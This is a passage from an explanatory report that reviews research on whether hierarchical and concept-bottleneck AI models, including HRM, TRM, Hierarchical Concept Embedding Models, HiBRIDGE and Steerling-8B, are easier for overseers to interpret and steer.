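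A designer who builds a hierarchy can also fix the map before training starts, for example by declaring that a particular number is "cooling" and that the engine score will be computed from it. Researchers then don't have to search for a map, so they can't fit one to the test, and a failed intervention counts against the model. This may be the best theoretical reason to build structure in instead of looking for it afterwards. But it still assumes that the number keeps its assigned meaning during training, and training for accuracy may push the model to encode other information in the number's decimal places.

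## Have models built as hierarchies proved easier to understand?

A designer can decide what each level of a hierarchy means before training, or leave the levels unlabelled and hope that training gives them sensible roles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle-solving network, has unlabelled levels. Hierarchical Concept Embedding Models, which classify images, and HiBRIDGE, which decides how a robot should take part in a group conversation, have levels named in ordinary language. Outside researchers have tested HRM far more than the other two, so most of the evidence concerns unlabelled levels.

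### A slow module and a fast one

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HRM, a small model with 27 million parameters from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. HRM learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, without writing out any reasoning. The puzzles were hard Sudokus (Sudoku-Extreme), shortest paths through 30-by-30 mazes (Maze-Hard), and ARC-AGI, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

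The network keeps two hidden states, a fast one called z_L and a slow one called z_H, and has a small transformer to update each:

fast update: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

slow update: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the encoded puzzle. In each segment, the fast module runs twice and the slow module runs once, and this sequence then repeats once. The network then turns z_H into an answer, and the next segment starts from the states that the last one ended with. The full 16 segments contain 64 fast updates and 32 slow ones. During training, the developers compare the answer with the correct one and adjust the parameters after every segment.

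Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as responsible for abstract planning and the fast one as handling detailed computation. If they are right, an overseer could read the plan from the slow module's state, z_H, and mostly ignore the fast module. The architecture seems to help, because the answer is computed only from z_H and the fast module can affect the answer only by changing z_H. But for a Sudoku, z_H contains 41,472 numbers, 512 for each of the 81 cells, and the designers didn't assign a meaning to any of them.

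Their main evidence for a division of labour is a comparison with the brains of mice. They measured how many directions each state varies in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. Four directions with equal variation give a ratio of 4, while two with variations of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one. In an untrained copy, both were about 41. In mice, regions higher up the cortical hierarchy also have higher ratios than lower ones.

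So training makes the two states different, but that doesn't show the slow state contains a plan. A state that only held the answers to many different Sudokus would also vary in many directions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

### How much the hierarchy adds to performance

HRM attracted attention for its scores, which Wang and colleagues credited largely to its hierarchical design. If a network without the hierarchy scores just as well, then the division into a planning module and an executing module probably doesn't explain the scores.

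ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, checked this within a few months in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of tasks, compared with the 40.3% its developers had reported on public ones, and 2% of the tasks in a harder second version of the benchmark. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score. HRM uses more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

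The number of segments mattered much more. Compared with one segment, two raised the score by 13 points and eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. When tested with only one segment, a network trained with up to 16 scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed HRM's slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight. The resulting model performed about as well as HRM or slightly better, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

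Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, proposed a simpler account of the two states. The slow state is the network's current answer, and the fast state is its rough working. A network that forgot its answer would have to store it among the working, and one that forgot its working wouldn't know how it had reached the answer, so it makes sense to keep both. This account needs no planner. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), built on this idea, uses one small network for both kinds of update. On Sudoku-Extreme, it beat HRM with less than a fifth of the parameters:

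| Model | Networks | Hidden states | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 55.0% |
| TRM | 1 | 2 | 87.4% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 1 | 2 | 56.5% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| TRM with a single state | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |

The shortcut in the third row saves memory by using only each module's last update to work out how to adjust the parameters. When TRM uses this shortcut, it does barely better than HRM, so most of TRM's improvement came from dropping it. Using separate networks for the two levels made the results worse. But merging the two states also made them worse, which suggests that some kind of split is useful.

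Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer an explanation that has nothing to do with planning. When they trained a plain single-state network, it got over 99% of its training Sudokus right but only 52–57% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised. They think that a slow state discourages this because information reaches the answer late and through a narrow route. To test the idea, they built a network with one state in which every number is a running average with its own speed:

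new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network output

The rate a runs from 1 for the fastest numbers to 1/49 for the slowest. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the fastest number becomes 1 immediately, while the slowest rises to 0.02, then 0.04, and reaches only 0.64 after 49 updates. The network computes its answer directly from only the slower half of the numbers. This version beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme and matched it on mazes.

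So a difference in speed may well help a network to generalise, although it doesn't require separate modules or separate states. Repeated updating matters more than separate modules or states. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained several networks of about HRM's size on the same Sudokus. A transformer that updated a single state 16 times solved 51.4% and slightly outperformed HRM, while one that ran only once never solved more than 0.4%. The 51.4% overstates the transformer's performance, because it comes from whichever of several checkpoints did best on the test puzzles. After two more passes through the training data, the same network solved only 25.4%. Still, the result shows that a network of this size can do the task without two levels.

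### Do the two states have different jobs?

A hierarchy could be unnecessary for performance and still make a model easier to understand, provided that each level did something an overseer could describe. One natural reading of "planning" is that the slow module deals with the whole puzzle and the fast one with small neighbourhoods. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested this by adding random noise to a state at one position and measuring how much of the resulting change stayed nearby:

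locality = change at nearby positions / change at all positions

In mazes, "nearby" meant at most one step away along the path. When HRM's slow state was disturbed, 37% of the change stayed nearby, compared with 2.6% for randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Slow updates were at least as local as fast ones for both HRM and TRM on all three kinds of puzzle. For TRM on mazes, the figures were 58% for slow updates and 3% for fast ones.

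This is nearly the opposite of what the names suggest. But in HRM's mazes, disturbances spread further when the slow state carried them from one cycle to the next, so the slow state may still help combine information from different parts of a puzzle. The samples were also small, with 30 to 50 puzzles per model and task.

Rodrigues and Kang asked which state the network depends on. They either set a state to zero at one step or replaced it with the corresponding state from a different puzzle, and then let the network continue. The table gives the change in percentage points, out of about 80% of cells correct for Sudoku and just over 90% of paths valid for mazes:

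| Intervention | Sudoku: correct cells | Maze: valid paths |
|---|---|---|
| Slow state set to zero at the last step | −26.0 | −38.5 |
| Fast state set to zero at any one step | −1.0 at worst | −4.5 at worst |
| Slow state copied from another puzzle at step 4 | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| Fast state copied from another puzzle at step 4 | −2.3 | −43.2 |

The Sudoku results fit Jolicoeur-Martineau's account well. The slow state holds the working answer. Replacing it with the slow state from another Sudoku pushes the output towards that other puzzle and even changes some of the digits printed in the original grid. The fast state has little effect at any single step.

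In mazes, the fast state holds the route for most of the run, and copying the slow state does little harm until the last step. Setting the fast state to zero lowers the score by at most 4.5 points, but replacing it with the fast state from another maze lowers it by over 40, presumably because the network can quickly rebuild a blank route but follows a wrong one. One kind of intervention therefore isn't enough, since a researcher who had only tried zeros would have concluded that the fast state was unimportant.

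HRM has the same architecture for Sudoku and mazes, but training it on each puzzle put the intermediate solution in a different place. An overseer who had learned from the Sudoku model to look for it in the slow state would look in the wrong place in the maze model.

Rodrigues and Kang still think the hierarchy helps with interpretability, because it gives researchers two states that they can change separately. This is more useful to someone with time to run these experiments than to an overseer, because somebody would have to repeat the experiments on each newly trained model before the overseer knew what either state was for.

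Knowing which state matters also doesn't explain what the numbers inside it mean. Probes could detect from either state whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, with about 88% accuracy. But removing the directions the probes had found did no more damage than removing random ones. The researchers then tried sparse autoencoders. Switching off the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features. No feature clearly tracked only one property, such as a repeated digit in a row.

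One possible reason was HRM's training shortcut, so Rodrigues and Kang trained a Sudoku version without it. Removing features then lowered accuracy far more, but removing the top 50 still had about the same effect as removing a random 50, with drops of 29.64 and 29.63 points. Better tools may yet find interpretable parts in HRM, but so far splitting the network in two has not made either half easier to understand.

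### Does HRM reason or guess?

The order in which HRM updates its answer might be informative even if its states are not. Wang and colleagues decoded an answer at each step to see how it changed. In mazes, the network seemed to explore several paths at once and then drop the bad ones. In Sudoku, it seemed to try possibilities and backtrack from dead ends, while on ARC-AGI it made small, steady improvements. Wang and colleagues said they could not determine which algorithms the network uses.

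Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's error on individual Sudokus. In a typical hard puzzle, the error drops quickly at first, stays flat for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment, which makes it look as if HRM gradually works out the solution.

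The average number of wrong cells can fall gradually even if each puzzle is solved suddenly. Suppose one puzzle has 20 wrong cells until step 4, another has 20 until step 9, and each then becomes completely correct. The average goes from 20 to 10 to 0, and with hundreds of puzzles solved at different steps, the decline would look smooth. Rodrigues and Kang's conclusion that HRM refines its solution step by step rests partly on averages of this kind, which can't show whether individual puzzles improve gradually.

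Ren and Liu also gave HRM some extremely easy puzzles, including Sudokus with a single empty cell. Although HRM can solve Sudokus that most people can't, it sometimes got these completely wrong. It sometimes found the answer and then kept updating until the answer was wrong again, and it remained stable on only about 75% of the easy puzzles. This happened because the network had trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. When the researchers added partly solved puzzles to the training data, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

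Ren and Liu explain the flat stretches by false fixed points, states that the network keeps returning to even though the answer is wrong. To see what these have in common, they counted rule violations in the decoded grids. A digit that appears three times in the same row, for example, adds 2 to the count. In the case they mapped in detail, the false fixed point had a slightly lower count than the grids around it, so any small change raised the count. They suggest that HRM behaves as if it were reducing this count, though they say it would be premature to conclude that it does.

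If HRM gets stuck on its first plausible answer, it should do better with several attempts. One way to give it more attempts is to relabel the digits, for example by swapping the 3s and 7s. The puzzle is logically the same, but the network processes it as a new one. Voting among the answers to nine relabelled versions of each puzzle raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten checkpoints from a single training run gave 64.2%. Both kinds of voting, together with the easier training puzzles, gave 96.9%.

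The relabelling result is probably the best evidence for "guessing", because someone who solved a Sudoku by logic wouldn't care which symbols it used. Whether to call the process guessing or a kind of search seems partly a matter of taste. It matters more to an overseer that the grids HRM produces along the way aren't reliable steps towards its answer, since a grid with only two violations may be about to become correct or may be where the model gets stuck.

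In Rodrigues and Kang's measurements, HRM's slow state on average settled down when the model solved a Sudoku and kept moving when it failed. An overseer could treat an unsettled state as a possible warning sign and distrust the answer. This would catch some failures, but not the ones in which HRM settles on a false fixed point.

Watching HRM run reveals less on ARC-AGI, where the aim is to work out a rule. ARC Prize found that when HRM answers, it receives only the input grid and an identifier for the task, not the task's worked examples. It has to have learned during training which rule goes with that identifier, so its two modules aren't inferring the rule from the examples while it runs. The approach also fails for any task whose identifier was not in the training data.

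### Concepts with sub-concepts

Researchers had to discover the roles of HRM's levels after training because nobody had assigned any. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes a Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model, in which training pushes each level to match labels, such as "contains vegetables" at the top and "contains onions" below it. If the model reports onions in a picture that has none, someone can see the mistake by looking at the picture. Nobody can check HRM's slow state this way, because nobody has said what it should contain.

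The model estimates a parent concept's probability in two ways and averages them. Positive sub-concepts occur only when the parent is present, so the highest of their probabilities, p⁺, is one estimate. Negative sub-concepts occur only when the parent is absent, so if the highest of theirs is p⁻, then 1 − p⁻ is another. The parent's probability is

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

For a made-up kitchen photo, suppose the model gives onions 0.9 and carrots 0.2, and gives 0.3 to "empty worktop", a negative sub-concept of "contains vegetables". Then p⁺ is 0.9, p⁻ is 0.3, and the probability of vegetables is ½ × (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. If a person says that the onions are really a bowl of eggs and sets their probability to 0, p⁺ falls to 0.2 and the parent falls to 0.45. (Strictly, the model uses a smooth approximation of the maximum, so that training can adjust it, but the difference is tiny.)

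An overseer can follow this formula much as the port inspector followed the ship's rating, because the parent depends on the highest of a few labelled numbers. But the formula assumes that the positive sub-concepts cover every case. If the photo shows a leek and the model has only learned about onions and carrots, p⁺ could be 0.1. If p⁻ is also 0.1, the model would put the chance of vegetables at 50%, though an overseer could at least see that the two estimates disagreed.

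Labels for every vegetable would be expensive, so Hill and colleagues developed a method called Concept Splitting to find sub-concepts automatically:

1. Train an ordinary concept embedding model, which has only one level, on broad labels such as "contains vegetables".
2. Collect the list of numbers (the embedding) that it produces for that concept in each training image, and separate the images where it thinks the concept is present from those where it thinks it is absent.
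3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each group. Each feature it finds becomes a candidate sub-concept, and each image gets a yes or no for it.
4. Train the two-level model on the original labels and the new ones. People can name a new sub-concept by looking at the images that activate it most.

The method works only if the embedding for "contains vegetables" also holds information about which vegetables they are. This is a form of leakage, because the name doesn't describe that information. Concept Splitting names some of it, which is sensible when the leakage already exists. But the final prediction still depends on the embeddings, not just the probabilities that people see, so any information the autoencoder misses can affect the answer without being named.

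Hill and colleagues report that the models were competitive with existing ones in accuracy on several datasets, and that their predictions improved when people corrected concepts at either level. They also made PseudoKitchens, a dataset of computer-generated kitchens in which every object is known exactly, so researchers can compare a discovered "onion" concept with where the onions actually are. This comparison is useful because tidy descriptions of autoencoder features are weak evidence by themselves.

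The user study supports the claim that people can make sense of the discovered sub-concepts. This matters because the automatic process that produced the labels could easily have found meaningless groups. But recognising a concept is easier than predicting what a model will do with it, and overseers often need to make that prediction.

### A robot that decides in stages

In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a system for a robot that talks with several people at once, one with a hierarchy and one without. The hierarchical version, HiBRIDGE, first decides whether to speak. If it speaks, it chooses what kind of thing to say and whether to address one person or everyone. A language model then supplies the words.

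The hierarchical version makes this choice in stages with ordinary names. It first decides whether to start something new or respond to what someone has said. A new contribution can be a question or a statement, and a response can be an acknowledgement, a follow-up or an answer. It then chooses whether to address an individual or the whole group. Another version chooses the audience first. The flat version treats the ten combinations as unrelated options and picks one.

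In tests on three datasets of group conversations with robots, the hierarchy did not reduce predictive accuracy. The consistent gains came from making the networks Bayesian, which means using a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single fixed one. The 12 participants in an in-person trial responded well to both the hierarchical and the flat Bayesian versions.

In a separate online study of 20 people, participants rated the hierarchical model's explanations of the robot's behaviour as more helpful for understanding the robot than the flat model's. They also preferred the hierarchical model's explanations.

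Twenty people is a small sample, and their ratings measure how helpful an explanation seemed, which is weaker evidence than a test of what they understood. People can prefer a well-organised explanation even if they learn nothing useful from it. Asking them to predict what the robot will do next would be a more demanding test.

The explanations people compared were post hoc, in the sense used earlier. Nigro and colleagues fitted decision trees to each model's predictions and used the paths through the trees as explanations. The stages in the hierarchical model are real choices with real labels, but the reasons given for each choice come from the tree, and the network's choice may have depended on something else.

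One could explain the flat model in stages too. If it picks "answer an individual", anyone can look up that an answer is a kind of response and report "the robot responded, by answering, to one person", just as the photo app looks up that a beagle is a dog. If people liked that explanation equally well, then they preferred a staged explanation, and whether the robot had decided in stages would not much matter.

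## Can a language model be made to predict through named concepts?

The image models in the last section needed labels for kitchens and vegetables. A language model needs a far longer list of concepts because it has to handle anything people write about. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, has over 33,000 concepts named before training began. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Steerling-8B builds on concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020.

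### Predicting through a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first part gives each concept an activation based on the input, here between 0 and 1. The second part predicts the answer from those activations alone. Training compares the activations with concept labels and the predicted answer with the correct one. In the original version, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, the second part is linear, so the score for each answer is a weighted sum of the concept activations.

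Take an invented bird classifier with three concepts and two answers:

- duck = 2 × webbed feet − 3 × hooked beak + 1 × swimming
- eagle = −1 × webbed feet + 3 × hooked beak

In one photo of a duck, the feet are under water and a shadow makes the beak look curved. The first part gives webbed feet 0.2, hooked beak 0.7 and swimming 0.9. The duck score is 0.4 − 2.1 + 0.9 = −0.8 and the eagle score is −0.2 + 2.1 = 1.9, so the model answers "eagle". A birdwatcher reads the activations, sees that the value for hooked beak is wrong and sets it to 0. The duck score becomes 1.3 and the eagle score becomes −0.2, so the model answers "duck".

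This works only if the score for "hooked beak" reflects only whether the bird has a hooked beak. Suppose the classifier also has to tell swans from geese. Both swim, both have webbed feet and neither has a hooked beak, so the three concepts can't separate them. But training rewards correct answers, so the first part can learn to separate them by scoring "swimming" at 0.95 for swans and 0.85 for geese. This is called leakage, and it is the same fault as the ship's age in the decimals of the cooling score. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues on leakage.

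If a model is more accurate than its concepts can explain, it must be getting information some other way. For example, it might tell swans from geese even though each of its concepts has the same true value for both. Rounding every activation to 0 or 1 would confirm that the model relies on this other information, because it could no longer tell the two apart.

Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the two parts separately and give the second part the true labels instead of the first part's activations. The second part then never learns to use the decimals in those activations. But it also never learns to handle the first part's mistakes, which it will receive as input in deployment, when true labels aren't available.

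Language adds a difficulty because no list of topics determines whether the next word is "the" or "a". In 2024 Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and colleagues extended the concept bottleneck to generative models and added a second group of concepts, without labels, to carry information the named ones miss. Steerling-8B has both named and unlabeled concepts.

### Where the names come from

Nobody had a suitable list of concepts, so the Guide Labs team built one, called Atlas:

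1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model tagged each chunk with words and phrases. This gave about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and threw out about 17,000 that did not hang together.
3. A language model named each remaining cluster, and the team merged near-duplicates.
4. They trained a classifier to recognise the concepts and ran it over the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

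The result has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 are topics, and the rest cover tone (about 80), references to demographic groups (38) and categories related to alignment (8).

Since a language model wrote both the tags and the names, a name could sound right without fitting anything people would recognise. To check this, the team ranked words by how typical they are of a concept:

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

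If "sonata" is one word in 1,000 in chunks about classical music and one in 100,000 overall, its lift there is 100. Nine people saw the top words for 100 concepts, without the names, and tried to name each list. They said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

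So the language model is good at naming lists of words, perhaps better than people are. But this test only compares names with text, so it can't show whether the part of Steerling-8B labelled "classical music" responds to classical music, which depends on training. The labels Steerling-8B trained on are also less accurate than the names. When another language model rated the classifier's choices on held-out text, they averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

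### One score as a sum

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. In training it fills in tokens that the developers have masked, and when writing it fills in blocks of 64 tokens, in any order within the block. Apart from that it is a fairly ordinary transformer with 32 layers. The concept module sits after the last layer, just before the model computes its logits, and splits each hidden state h into three parts:

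h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of kᵢKᵢ over the known concepts, where kᵢ is a concept's activation, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is its direction, a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual, ε, is whatever is left.

The model gets the logit for a token y by multiplying the hidden state by that token's weights W_y and adding up, so the logit splits in the same way:

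ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the model is filling in the word after "She sat down at the". With invented numbers, the logit for "piano" might break down like this:

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: classical music | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Known: home furniture | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Known: technical tone | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
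| Unknown: number 48,210 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Other unknown concepts | | | 0.7 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |
| **Logit for "piano"** | | | **5.7** |

Real sums have more terms, but the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token. If someone switches off "classical music" in the module, the logit falls by exactly 1.8, to 3.9, and they can calculate this without running the model. No explanation of an ordinary language model in this report guarantees that a change will have exactly the predicted effect.

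An exact sum can still explain very little, which is why coverage is one of the five conditions. Even random directions would give an exact sum, because a large residual would make up the difference. As Madsen and colleagues point out, with the residual included, the output layer receives the same hidden state that the transformer produced. An edit works only if the residual stays fixed. If the software recalculated it after someone switched off "classical music", the residual would add back the missing 1.8 and the logit would return to 5.7.

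Training therefore has to keep the residual small and the names accurate.

### What each loss prevents

Training minimises the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

| Loss | What it rewards | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Filling in masked tokens correctly | A model that writes badly |
| Concept | Known activations that match the labels | Names that don't fit |
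| Reconstruction | Unknown concepts that rebuild what the known ones leave out | A residual that does most of the work |
| Independence | Known and unknown parts that don't vary together | Unknown concepts that duplicate known ones |

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk without saying which words express the concept. It combines the activations at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

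k_chunk = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

Token activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. One high activation is enough to make the result high, so the model can learn where the concept occurs without being given its location.

Two other techniques are more direct. The developers randomly dropped the residual during training so that the output layer couldn't depend on it. To discourage leakage, they also followed Koh and colleagues in giving the output layer the true concept labels some of the time. They did this always at first, half the time by the end of the main run, and never by the end of a shorter second stage.

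In a trial on a smaller model, the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 when the developers let the share of true labels fall to zero early on. It reached about 3.7 when they kept the share at half. Leakage may explain the difference, since without true labels the language loss can train the model to use the concepts for other purposes. Another possibility is that poor early guesses about which concepts are present blur what each direction represents. The two versions wrote equally well, so the usual capability tests would not have revealed the difference.

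### How much of a prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a logit that comes from concepts:

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the piano example, this share is 5.1/5.7, or 89%. For Steerling-8B, it averaged 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after the second stage and 89.3% after the company trained the model to follow instructions. The residual accounts for the other 11–15%.

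Those percentages combine the known and unknown concepts, and the paper gives no separate figure for each. In the piano example, concepts that had names before training contribute only 2.0 of the 5.7, or 35%, but the overall share could be well above or below that. The overall share is probably the most important missing number for an overseer, because a contribution from unknown concept 48,210 explains little until somebody finds out what that concept is.

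The formula also ignores the signs of the contributions. If the known concepts add 10 to the logit, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the contribution score is 95%, even though removing the residual would halve the logit from 2 to 1.

Deleting the residual after training is a more informative test. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the concepts together carry most of what the model needs for those tasks. But when the team trained a small model without a residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual.

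This fits poorly with the company's earlier results. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design with no residual and reported benchmark scores close to those of ordinary models. The later trial stored the unknown concepts in a compressed form, which saves a lot of memory but may have made the residual harder to do without.

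The model learns its unknown concepts by rebuilding part of the hidden state from a limited number of active features. This is close to what a sparse autoencoder does, except that it happens while the model trains. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 of these concepts. The same post criticises post hoc methods on the grounds that there are infinitely many ways to break up a model's activations and no ground truth to favour one of them. The criticism is fair, but it seems to apply to the unknown concepts too, as people can only name them after training.

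### Do the known concepts match their names?

To check the known concepts, the team took the tokens that each one promotes most and asked a language model to rate how well they fit the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that the tokens mostly fit, with minor noise, and 3 means that a significant number are off topic. This is encouraging because the score had already reached 3.73 before the second stage of training, when this fit was first rewarded directly.

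It doesn't test for leakage, though. The "sports" concept from earlier, which also carries information about gender, could get a perfect score because "he" and "she" wouldn't be among the tokens it promotes most. The other measures wouldn't detect this either. The independence loss, for example, only compares known concepts with unknown ones. Someone would have to look for the extra information, perhaps by comparing the concept's effect on "he" with its effect on "she".

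The concept loss of 0.002 on new text is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because a model that ignored the text could score about the same. The labelling classifier picked about eight concepts per chunk in tests, and giving every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would also produce an average loss of about 0.002. The release announcement gives a more useful measure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This means that if we pick one text with a concept and one without it, the model gives the concept a higher activation in the first text about 96% of the time.

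### Steering by concept

An overseer may want to suppress the concepts behind a bad output. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes first an audit to find these concepts, then a fix that suppresses them. One of its examples is a prompt that gets the model to explain how to make explosives.

To amplify a concept, the software adds its direction to the hidden states in the later layers of the transformer:

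h ← h + γe

Here e is the concept's direction scaled to length 1. The software sets the strength γ separately for each concept, so that every concept gives the same boost to the token it affects most.

Suppressing a concept is harder. Subtracting its direction lowers the logits of tokens that align with it but raises the logits of tokens that point in the opposite direction. For example, subtracting "academic and commercial publishing" made the model more likely to produce unrelated words such as "breakpoints". The team now also subtracts the concept's effect from the logits, but only for tokens that the concept promotes.

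The model did not take to steering at first. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active however hard the researchers pushed, apparently because the model had never met such a push in training. They then added short phases that rewarded it for recognising an injected concept and for choosing words typical of it. A language model judged the results on 72 concepts, with scores from 0 to 2:

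| Method | Concept present | Writing quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering puts more of the concept into the text than prompting does, but it makes the writing worse. Even after special training, its combined score is no better than the earlier score from describing the concept in the prompt. Steering might still be preferable where a user could persuade the model to ignore an instruction. This test doesn't measure that, and it doesn't measure suppression either.

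The exact arithmetic of the piano example does not apply to this kind of steering, because the push passes through ordinary transformer layers before it reaches the concept module. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) worked with common language models and trained a single direction that steered towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of directions that each worked alone but steered towards something unrelated when added together. He did not test Steerling-8B, whose training may make steering more predictable, but an overseer should still check what a push does at the strength they intend to use.

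*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) is more pessimistic. The researchers overwrote known concepts in Steerling-8B with chosen values and also ran experiments on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper concludes that methods of this kind cannot correct language models' errors. But it describes all 33,732 known concepts as medical, when only about 8% are, so the experiments may not have been the fairest test of what Steerling-8B's concepts can do.

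### Does the price grow with the model?

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small cost that stays the same as models grow. Madsen and colleagues tested this with four families of models. Two were ordinary: an autoregressive one, which predicts the next token from left to right, and a diffusion one. The other two were the same designs with a concept module. The team trained models of several sizes at four compute budgets per family, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each budget:

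L = a × C^α

where C is compute and a more negative α means that the loss falls faster.

| Family | α | Fall in loss for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 13% |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 15% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% |

The paper's "small, fixed offset" refers to these differences in exponents, which don't convert into a constant gap in loss because curves with different exponents aren't parallel. Taken literally, the exponents imply that models with concepts improve faster and eventually overtake the others, but Madsen and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They think the smallest models with concepts do unusually badly because the library stays the same size whatever the size of the model. The concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and 4% of Steerling-8B, so part of the apparent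 improvement comes from the module's shrinking share of the model.

The experiment does support the claim that the performance penalty from using concepts did not grow over the range of compute tested. The paper describes this range as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times more compute than the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the best-fitting curve for small models predicted. Guide Labs did not train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, so nobody knows how large the penalty is at 8 billion parameters.

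The measures of interpretability all improved with compute in both families. The team also used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's scores:

| Measure | Trend with more compute | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Falls (better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Falls (better) | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Contribution of concepts | Rises (better) | 91.5% | 87.6% |
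| Match with names, out of 5 | Rises (better) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

This goes against the worry that larger models will find ways around the structure their designers impose. But the finding is less settled than the paper's summary suggests, because compute alone explained between half and three-quarters of the variation, and in the company's 2025 experiments, the ability to detect concepts had stayed flat as models grew. Training the finished model to follow instructions also raised its independence loss to 2.86, so known and unknown concepts overlapped more than before. That is a concern because developers usually train models this way before people use them.

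On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, against 57.8% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The claim that it comes within about 10% of its peers is based on these averages. It beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but was well behind OLMo 2 7B, which scored 67.3%. The version that follows instructions was further behind its peers, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks against 45.4% for five other models, a relative shortfall of about 26%.

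Not all of this is due to interpretability. Steerling-8B had less compute, and the team says it made mistakes in the main run, such as masking too much of the text and including too little mathematics and code. The comparison shows that a model built this way can be useful, but not how good the same model would have been without concepts.

### What the concepts leave unexplained

The concept module explains only the last step of a long computation. If Steerling-8B were asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its module might show that "Texas" and "state capitals" raised the logit for "Austin", but the 32 layers that activated those concepts would be as opaque as any other model's. If "state capitals" were active by mistake, the concepts' contributions to the logit would show how the mistake affected the answer but not what caused it.

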